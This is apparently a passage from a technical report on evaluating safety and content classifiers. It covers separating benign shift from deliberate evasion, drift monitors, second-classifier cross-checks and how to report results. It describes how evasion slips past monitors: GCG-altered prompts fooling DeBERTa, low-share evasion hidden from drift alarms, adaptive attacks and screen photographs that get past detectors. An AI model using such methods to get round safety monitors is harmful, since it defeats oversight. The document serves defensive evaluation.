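More specific evidence can raise the probability again. Suppose the logs also show a different alteration in each retry, and this is 20 times as common in evasion cases as in ordinary ones. In the last row, the probability would rise from 11% to about 71%. This calculation is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Retries and linked accounts often aren't independent, since a single post in a group chat can produce both.

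An operator could record a failure as "evasion" when investigators put the probability of evasion above 90%, as "ordinary cause" when they put it below 10%, and as "undetermined" in between. Without the "undetermined" category, investigators have to guess, and their guesses later look like findings. A colleague can check the investigators' stated confidence by planting cases with a known origin among the real ones and seeing how often the investigators are right.

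### Alarms on classifier scores

Operators cannot investigate every item, so they also monitor traffic automatically. A common method applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a sliding window, comparing the latest scores, say the last 100, with a fixed reference set from normal operation. For every possible score *x*, it calculates the share of scores at or below *x* in each set, and it reports the largest difference:

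D = maxₓ |F_recent(*x*) − F_reference(*x*)|

If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold chosen on normal traffic.

Leong tested this on four classifiers and five kinds of shift, in 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the other 13.2% had false alarms, either before the shift or on the unshifted stream.

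This was an easy test, because each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If only a share *m* of the traffic changes, then apart from random variation, D is *m* times what it would be if all the traffic changed, so it cannot exceed *m*. Evasion in 1% of traffic can therefore add at most 0.01 to D, while chance alone commonly produces differences of about 0.1 in a window of 100 scores. In one of Leong's simulations, at least 20% of the traffic had to change before the monitor detected the shift 80% of the time.

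Variety in harmless prompts can also trigger the alarm. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included conversation, program code and creative writing, the share of harmless streams (not individual prompts) that triggered an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing the threshold on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

An alarm shows that the classifier's scores changed, but not why they changed or whether the classifier became less accurate. New customers who ask harmless questions in an unfamiliar style can change the scores without causing any errors. Accuracy can also fall while the scores look normal, which tends to happen when evasion succeeds. Leong tested the monitors on 22 attack prompts that had fooled a small text classifier called DeBERTa. DeBERTa's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks scored as low as harmless prompts.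 The runs all used the same 22 prompts, so they are not independent tests.

Monitoring the inputs instead of the scores has a similar weakness. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who make their transactions resemble legitimate ones, so the inputs look normal while the fraud detector fails. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) argues more generally that tests of the inputs may not distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones when the true labels arrive late.

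Some statistical tests can distinguish an attack from a benign shift under favourable conditions. *USAD* (2026) compared batches of ordinary photographs from a slightly different source with batches that a standard attack had altered. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary batches, its two test statistics detected more than 99% of the attacked ones. But a real evader's pictures would be mixed in with other people's, and the evader might adapt to the test. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors, so operators need to test the drift detector against attacks separately.

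### Comparison with a second classifier

A second classifier can reveal evasions that leave the first one's scores looking normal. An attack designed to fool one classifier often fails against another, so a large difference between their scores is a sign of possible evasion. Leong used GCG to modify 100 harmful prompts to fool DeBERTa, which scored 49 of them as safe. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard 3's flagged 37 of these 49. The same comparison flagged only 6 prompts when Leong appended random text of the same length instead, so strange-looking text alone does not explain the result.

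The comparison fails when both classifiers make the same mistake. It missed 12 of the 49 prompts, and an attacker with copies of both classifiers can try to cause such shared mistakes. In a test with two closely related classifiers, an attack on both at once succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged. Adding a second comparison classifier to the first test raised detection to 48 of 49, but every extra classifier adds false alarms.

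False alarms matter because evasion is rare. Leong set the disagreement threshold so that 5% of clean inputs exceeded it, which would produce 5,000 flags per 100,000 ordinary prompts. A different rule flags a prompt only when the first classifier labels it safe and GPT-4o mini labels it harmful. This rule caught 41 of the 49 and flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts, or about 700 per 100,000.

Leong suggests, as a rule of thumb for sorting cases, treating strong disagreement between the two classifiers without a drift alarm as suspected targeted evasion. Such disagreement is a good reason to examine an item, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the second classifier would also disagree if the first had never learned to recognise some plainly worded request. To tell these causes apart, the investigator can remove the suspicious part of the item and score the rest again. If the first classifier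 now catches the request, the removed part caused the miss.

### Estimating errors without new labels

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (RCV; Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) estimates how likely each of a classifier's verdicts is to be wrong. It uses two small probes trained on the classifier's internal activations. One covers items the classifier labelled safe, where the only possible error is a miss, and the other covers items it labelled unsafe, where the only possible error is a false alarm. Training requires examples labelled under the operator's own policy, but the trained probes run on live traffic without new labels.

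Adding up the estimates gives an approximate miss rate. Suppose the classifier labels 10,000 items safe, with an average estimated error of 1%, and 1,000 items unsafe, with an average of 10%. It has then missed about 100 harmful items and caught about 900, which is a miss rate of about 10%. RCV can also reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. In tests on three classifiers and two datasets, this recovered between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed, but it raised the false alarm rate in three of the six combinations.

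This arithmetic works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that verdicts with an estimated error of 10% are wrong 10% of the time. Sandoval and Topcu prove that the average is correct in that case, and point out that drift can break the calibration. RCV's error estimates are therefore least reliable when traffic is changing, which is when operators most need them. The estimates are useful for deciding what to check, but someone still has to label new items after an alarm.

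As an alarm, RCV was not clearly better than the simpler Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores. In 100 runs, the researchers gradually added items from a category of harm that was absent from the probes' training data. Both methods detected all 100 changes, RCV typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at 13.4%. But in 90 runs on unchanged traffic, RCV raised 14 false alarms and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised none. The experiment mainly tests benign shift because nobody had altered the items in response to the classifier, although the researchers call the additions attack campaigns.

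RCV has the advantage of indicating whether an error is a miss or a false alarm, because the two affect different probes. But it needs access to the classifier's internal activations, which operators who rent a classifier usually don't have.

### The misses nobody finds

Investigators can assign causes only to misses that someone has discovered, and successful evasions are the least likely to be discovered. Neither the uploader nor the people who wanted the content will report them. Suppose a classifier misses 800 items for ordinary reasons and 200 through evasion, and the operator discovers half of the ordinary misses but only 5% of the evasions. The case files then contain 400 ordinary misses and 10 evasions, so evasion appears to account for about 2% of misses when its true share is 20%.

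The error carries over into later investigations if the operator uses the case files to set the prior. If investigators find most misses by searching for repeated retries, the bias is in the opposite direction, and evasion will look more common than it is.

A random sample of items labelled acceptable avoids this bias, but harmful items may be so rare that reviewers find none. Sampling suspicious items heavily, while still sampling the rest, is more efficient. Suppose a second classifier flags 7,000 of a million items that the first labelled acceptable. Reviewers read 700 of the flagged items and find 70 misses, which suggests about 700 misses among all the flagged items. They also read 3,000 unflagged items and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the other 993,000 items, or about 990, could still be misses. The unflagged items could therefore include more misses than the flagged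 ones.

Waiting for alarms cannot replace this sampling, because alarms can miss a change. In some of Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, new categories arrived one after another, and RCV's reference data came to include the earlier ones. In two of the five sequences, the last category triggered no alarm. Without an alarm, there was no audit and there were no new labels, so an operator could not have known whether the change was harmless.

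### People who only shared a file

Wrongly attributing a failure to evasion can harm people who did nothing to evade the classifier. In *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it*, Meta describes reviewing 150 accounts that it had reported for uploading child sexual abuse material. It estimated that the people behind more than 75% of them showed no intention of harming a child and had shared the material for other reasons, such as outrage or poor humour. Meta's *Help protect children campaign* adds that people often share such material to warn friends and family.

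Meta cautions that the figures are not precise, and wanting to harm a child is different from wanting to fool a classifier. But someone who forwards a file in outrage also forwards any changes an evader made to it. The file may therefore be good evidence that whoever altered it was trying to evade detection, while revealing almost nothing about the person who forwarded it.

People who report a file can also come under suspicion themselves. In 2017, BBC journalists investigating Facebook sent the company abusive images they had found on its site, and Facebook reported the journalists to the authorities, according to IBTimes UK's *Facebook 'failed' to rid platform of explicit child images*. Facebook said it had followed standard industry practice. Facebook (2021) later published a taxonomy of sharers' intentions, which draws on earlier work that put journalists, vigilantes and pranksters in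 a separate category.

Less serious mistakes matter too. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that some people who had used language models for mental health support felt frustrated, insulted or watched when the model treated their harmless messages as risky. They would have preferred the model to ask what they meant.

How confident an operator must be before penalizing someone depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If wrongly suspending one person is as bad as leaving nine evaders active, the operator should suspend an account only when the probability that its owner evaded the classifier exceeds 90%. A 90% probability that somebody altered the file is not enough, because it may have been someone else.

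### Matching the response to the cause

Removing harmful material, and reporting it where the law requires, does not depend on why the classifier missed it. The other responses do:

| Cause of the miss | Repair | Action for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses the unaltered content | Add labelled examples of it and retrain | None |
| Ordinary change to the content | Train on the change, or use a matcher that tolerates it | None |
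| Change to the system | Undo the change or choose a new threshold, then retest both error rates | None |
| Copied evasion | Add the circulating version and close variants to the training data | Only with evidence that the person knew its purpose |
| Evasion that adapts to refusals | Limit attempts, repair the weakness and attack the repaired classifier | Restrict the accounts responsible, with a way to appeal |
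| Undetermined | Keep the records and sample similar traffic | None |

The operator should test any repair for both missed harmful items and harmless items wrongly flagged. Sandoval and Topcu counted a drift episode as repaired if the updated system came within 5 percentage points of its earlier performance. By that measure, 79 of their 100 episodes were repaired, typically after labelling 600 items, but the updated system caught more harmful items than it had just before the update in only 44 of those 79.

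The results of a repair provide further evidence about the cause. If the misses stop once the matcher tolerates the app's crop, the cause was probably benign shift. If new misses appear from the same accounts within days, each with a slightly different crop, somebody is probably adapting to the classifier, and the investigator should revise the recorded cause.

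## Reporting the two results

Testing a classifier against both benign shift and evasion produces at least two miss rates, but readers often want a single figure. To combine the rates, the evaluator must assume how much of the harmful material is evasive, and that assumption can determine which of two classifiers looks better.

### How the traffic mix decides the ranking

Suppose classifier A misses 10% of ordinary harmful items and 40% of evasive ones, while classifier B misses 3% and 70%. If a share *s* of the harmful items is evasive, their combined miss rates are:

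A: (1 − *s*) × 10% + *s* × 40% = 10% + 30% × *s*

B: (1 − *s*) × 3% + *s* × 70% = 3% + 67% × *s*

The two are equal when *s* is 7/37, or about 19%. Below that share B looks better, and above it A does.

| Evasive share of harmful items | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 13% | 9.7% |
| 19% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 36.5% |

An evaluator whose test set has 900 ordinary items and 100 evasive ones would recommend B. A colleague with 500 of each would recommend A, although both measured the same error rates on each type of item.

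Measuring the share of evasive items in live traffic helps only for a while, because attackers can change it. Suppose an operator receives 950 ordinary harmful items and 50 evasive ones a day, and installs B because it misses fewer in total (about 64, against 115 for A). People then learn that altered items usually get through, and send 500 of them a day. Although neither classifier has changed, B now misses about 379 items a day, while A would have missed 295.

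The 19% crossover also depends on treating all misses as equally harmful. If a missed evasive item does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, A's misses do less total harm once about 4.5% of the harmful items are evasive.

With the two separate miss rates, readers can calculate a combined rate for any mix of items, but they can't recover the separate rates from a combined one. For example, if 10% of items are evasive, a combined miss rate of 13% fits both classifier A and a classifier that misses 5% of ordinary items and 85% of evasive ones.

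### Gemini's weighted error

Kramár and colleagues used a composite score for their cyber-misuse probes. It is a weighted average of nine error rates, one for each test set:

weighted error = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *e*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is the miss rate or false alarm rate on test set *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The stated weights are:

| Test sets | Number of sets | Weight of each | Share of the total weight |
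|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary harmless traffic | 2 | 50 | 77.5% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks | 2 | 2 | 3.1% |
| Misses on plain harmful requests, short and long | 2 | 5 | 7.8% |
| Misses on attempts at evasion | 3 | 5 | 11.6% |

Ordinary traffic is weighted heavily because the researchers want the classifier to almost never flag it. With these weights, missing another 10% of the red-teaming set raises the composite by about 0.4 percentage points, as does flagging another 1% of one set of ordinary traffic.

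One of the score's two uses was to choose each probe's threshold automatically, which requires a single quantity to minimise. The data for this step contained only ordinary harmless prompts and plain, short harmful requests, so evasion attempts did not influence the thresholds.

The merged score was also used to rank the classifiers, but it hides large differences between them. The rolling-window probe scored 2.64% and a probe found by an automated design search scored 2.53%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the rolling-window probe missed 2.41% of the known jailbreaks and 42.46% of the red-teaming set, while the other probe missed 11.28% and 27.61%. The rolling-window probe is therefore the better choice for an operator who worries about copied jailbreaks, and the other probe is better for one who worries about rewritten requests.

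The published composites also don't match the stated weights. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the nine error rates give 3.14% with those weights, but Kramár and colleagues report 2.04%, which is the result if misses have a weight of 2 instead of 5. The figures for the other leading classifiers also fit a weight of 2, apart from rounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second in the published list but fourth with the stated weights, behind two of the probes. Readers can discover this only because the researchers published all nine rates for every classifier, which is good practice when using a composite.

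### A specimen report

The following specimen is for an invented media detector that looks for graphic violence in pictures on a photo-sharing service. All its figures are invented too. It opens with the conditions that apply to every result:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | Version 3.2, tested in October 2026 |
| Threshold | 0.80 throughout |
| Harmful items | 2,000 violent pictures from random samples of uploads, none of them in the training data |
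| Acceptable items | 10,000 pictures from the same samples |
| Labels | Two reviewers for each picture and each altered version, who did not see the detector's verdicts |
| Attackers | Three outside testers, 120 hours of work in total |
| Successful attack | The detector labels the picture acceptable, and both reviewers still recognise the violence |

The results for benign shift come next, with 95% margins of error in percentage points:

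| Processing | Share of uploads | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4.0% ± 0.9 | 0.50% ± 0.14 |
| Compression by the service | 65% | 5.0% ± 1.0 | 0.60% ± 0.15 |
| Cropping, then compression | 12% | 8.0% ± 1.2 | 0.60% ± 0.15 |
| Photograph of a screen, then compression | 3% | 22.0% ± 1.8 | 1.50% ± 0.24 |
| All uploads, weighted by share | 100% | 5.7% ± 1.0 | 0.61% ± 0.15 |

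The evaluators put all 2,000 violent pictures through every kind of processing, so the "none" row is also the unmodified baseline. They estimated each kind's share of uploads from a random sample of 1,000. Photographs of screens could plausibly make up 2% to 4% of uploads, and varying their share within that range would move the weighted miss rate by less than 0.2 points.

The testers used 200 of the violent pictures to attack the detector, first directly and then through a closed copy of the service, which compressed each picture before passing it to the detector. The last column therefore gives the results for attack and compression combined.

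| Attack | Access to the detector | Budget per picture | Pictures past the detector alone | Pictures past the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, picture unaltered | None | 1 upload | 4% | 5% |
| Static: ten published edits | None | 10 uploads | 31% | 27% |
| Adaptive | Sees which uploads disappear | 10 uploads | 38% | 36% |
| Adaptive | Sees which uploads disappear | 100 uploads | 57% | 55% |
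| Adaptive | Has a copy of the detector | 1 hour of computing, 1 upload | 94% | 71% |

The margin of error is at most 7 points. It covers only the choice of pictures, so a more skilled team might do better with the same budget, even beyond that margin. The threshold is unchanged, so the false alarm rate of 0.61% on ordinary uploads applies to every row of this table. When the evaluators made the ten published edits to acceptable pictures, the detector flagged 1.1% of the edited versions.

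Under "not tested", the report lists video, printed and scanned pictures, attackers who use several accounts at once, attacks that use more than 100 uploads, and attempts to make harmless pictures trigger alarms.

It ends with a summary for people who will read nothing else: "The detector misses about 6 in 100 violent pictures in ordinary use. People who can see which uploads disappear, and who try 100 versions, get more than half of their pictures through. It wrongly flags about 6 in 1,000 acceptable pictures."

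Photographs of screens have by far the highest miss rate but account for only about 12% of the ordinary misses, while plain compressed pictures account for more than half. An operator could therefore prevent more misses by improving the detector on compressed pictures. Capping uploads of near-identical pictures at ten would lower a patient evader's success rate from 55% to 36%. Keeping the detector's files secret is also worth some expense.

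A report on a text filter can use the same layout, with rewording, long documents and new languages in place of compression and cropping. The tables need one more column for inputs on which the filter gave no valid verdict.

### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, is the nearest official model for this layout. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply. The Code mainly covers two kinds of mark and the detectors that look for them. The marks are signed information attached to a file and watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the content itself.

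Under Measure 3.2, companies that sign the Code test how accurately their detectors work on unaltered content, and how the accuracy varies with length, size and subject. As far as possible, they test on data not used in training. Measure 3.3 deals with altered content in two steps. The first covers "typical processing operations", such as compression, cropping and filming a screen, and the second covers malicious behaviour, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content. Signatories must use the same performance metrics for both steps as for unaltered content.

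A report should therefore give the baseline result, then results after ordinary processing, then results under attack, all on the same scale. A company that follows this outline can't present a good result on compressed pictures as evidence that its watermark withstands deliberate removal.

Signatories choose "plausible real-world threats", but the Code does not fix an attack budget, such as a number of attempts, hours of work or level of access. Two companies could test the same detector, one with ten attempts per picture and the other with 10,000, and honestly report very different error rates under the same heading. The Code also sets no maximum error rate and no weights for the processing operations, though Measure 4.2 requires conditions that represent real-world use. Signatories use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they do not have to bring in independent experts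 for red teaming.

"The same metrics" also needs care, because the glossary explains an error rate as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated, which, read literally, covers only false alarms. Stripping the watermark from a generated picture causes a miss, and copying a watermark onto a real photograph causes a false alarm. A company that reported only one kind of error could overlook half of the attacks that Measure 3.3 lists.

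The list of typical processing includes paraphrasing, mirroring and homoglyphs, which are characters from different alphabets that look alike. Like any list of operations, it doesn't distinguish accidental from deliberate use. Someone who writes in both Russian and English may leave a Cyrillic "а" in an English word by accident. But according to the glossary, people may also exploit homoglyphs to confuse detectors, and a program may swap letters one at a time until the detector no longer finds the watermark. An evaluator can comply with the Code and still separate the two cases by testing homoglyphs at their natural frequency in the first step and homoglyphs chosen for their effect on the detector in the second.

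The Code covers only AI-generated content, which need not be harmful, and none of these measures applies to jailbreak filters, misuse classifiers or oversight monitors. Developers of those systems can use the outline, but the Code doesn't require them to.

The Code is now in use. It came out on 10 June 2026, and the EU will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's overview page of the same name. The European Commission (2026) and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The testing rules are in the section for providers, which has 95 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

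The marking duty is law, whether or not a company signs. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market by then, a grace period ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Large companies that break the rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

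### Guidance on safeguards and attacks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step process for filters against misuse. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The first statement should name the kinds of attacker and any assumptions about them, information that the EU Code leaves to each company.

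The evidence can come from red teaming, tests on existing datasets or automated attacks. A report should present these separately, because an existing dataset may contain plain requests, old jailbreaks or both. The institute gives new jailbreaks as an example of why reassessment is needed. An update to the underlying model is an equally good reason, so the plan should name both.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. An evaluator can use its categories as the rows of an attack table. For instance, evasion by someone who can only send queries has its own category and identifier, which two companies can cite to make clear that they mean the same thing. The taxonomy expressly excludes failures outside adversarial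 use, such as plain inaccuracy, so an evaluator needs another source for the benign half of a report.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to a reporting format. It recommends shared benchmarks with separate results for each category of biological risk, false alarm rates on harmless prompts, and standard reporting of how easily people can bypass the safeguards. It also recommends that companies report separately on each major way they offer a model, rather than once for the whole model. This makes sense for classifiers, because vetted researchers may get a looser filter than the public does, and results for one filter are weak evidence of how the other performs.

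A related proposal, *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), shows that companies and outside experts can work on a common format. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies on how to report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. These tests measure what a model can do, but reports on safeguards also need enough detail for outsiders to judge a result.

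### What system cards disclose

AI companies publish many of their safeguard results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that its own staff and outsiders red-teamed its cyber safeguards, and concludes that breaking them is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". To compare this conclusion with another company's, readers also need to know the attackers' budget and what counted as breaking the safeguards.

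People can publicly dispute what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. If a success criterion had been published before the launch, outsiders could have checked the claim against it.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The level depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. There could still be any number of jailbreaks at lower levels. An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed rather than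 how severe they are, so a report can usefully give both.

According to the same card, Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5.1, so its classifiers block some harmless requests that look a little like dangerous ones. They still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they trigger more readily than Opus 5's. In August, an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards made the system switch to a less capable model about 85% less often, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

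This is a large improvement for users. But an 85% cut can take a rate from 2% to 0.3% or from 0.2% to 0.03%, so an evaluator also needs the starting rate. After loosening a filter, a company needs to repeat the attack tests, because the earlier results came from a different system.

Outsiders have begun to review system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is, and compares it with four earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Reviews like this would be easier if every card had the same two tables, one for ordinary use and one for attacks.

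### Objections to separate reporting

The boundary between ordinary change and evasion can be somewhat arbitrary, so reporting two separate rates may suggest more precision than the labels support. Sellers may invent drug slang to dodge a filter, for example, and others then sometimes use it innocently. An evaluator can find out how much this matters by counting the doubtful items both ways. Suppose a filter misses 32 of 800 clearly ordinary items, 40 of 100 clear attacks and 25 of 100 doubtful items. The benign miss rate is 4.0% without the doubtful items and 6.3% with them. The miss rate for static attacks is 40% without them and 32.5% with them. The two rates remain far apart however the doubtful items are classified, and merging everything into a single rate of 9.7% would hide more than a few debatable labels do. If the two ranges overlapped, the evaluator should say that the test could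 not separate the two kinds of failure.

The cost of running two tests is a more practical worry, especially for small companies. Software can compress 2,000 pictures in minutes, whereas an adaptive attack takes skilled people days or weeks. But a combined score doesn't reduce the cost, because it requires the same two tests. A company can save money only by skipping one, and it should then report that test as "not tested". Which test to run first depends on who uses the system. People will try to evade a public filter against weapons requests within hours, but they may never try to evade a detector that sorts a newspaper's own photo archive.

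Both tests can use the same labelled items, which reduces the work. Under the EU Code, companies that build on someone else's model may also rely on the supplier's tests. This is reasonable for attacks on a safety classifier itself, but less so for benign shift, which depends on what each company's own users do.

The people who approve a release have to answer yes or no, but they can base that answer on several limits instead of one number. With separate limits, a very low miss rate on ordinary pictures cannot compensate for a failure under attack, as it could if the two results were averaged. The operator of the invented picture detector might require a benign miss rate of at most 7%, a false alarm rate of at most 1%, and a success rate of at most 60% for attackers with 100 uploads. The detector meets all three limits.

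Fixed limits are crude, and a company may prefer to argue its case in detail. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute gives an example of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. GovAI sketches a more compact solution, where evaluators combine several results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. These levels are convenient summaries as long as the separate results stay available.

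If a decision requires a single miss rate, the evaluator can calculate it last and state the assumed mix beside it. For the picture detector, the combined rate is about 8% if evaders own 5% of the violent pictures and about 20% if they own 30%, counting each picture once however many versions its owner uploads. Reporting both figures shows the decision-maker how much the combined rate depends on a guess about evaders.

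The most serious objection to publishing evasion results is that they help attackers. Anthropic's severity scale gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. A report should therefore describe budgets, access and success rates but leave out the prompts or edits that worked, which the developer and the auditors can have in a separate file. The AI Security Institute similarly suggests sharing the full justification with relevant third parties and publishing a version without the sensitive parts.

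Rates alone also give attackers some information. An attacker who reads that 55% of pictures get through within 100 uploads learns that repeated attempts often work. That is a modest gain, since attackers can learn the same thing by trying, whereas customers and regulators usually can't run such a test themselves. The benign results may help attackers more, because a miss rate of 22% for photographs of screens reveals a way past the classifier that needs no technical skill. Until the developer has fixed a weakness like that, the public version could give only the weighted rate of 5.7%, and the full table could go to those who need it.

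How long to withhold such details depends on whether the flaw can be fixed. Software companies commonly keep a flaw confidential until they have a patch, then publish it so that others can protect themselves. Some classifier weaknesses have no quick fix, which Anthropic treats as a reason to rate a jailbreak as more severe. In these cases, the operator can withhold the technique for longer, but should still publish the success rate so that people who rely on the classifier know they need other protection in the meantime.
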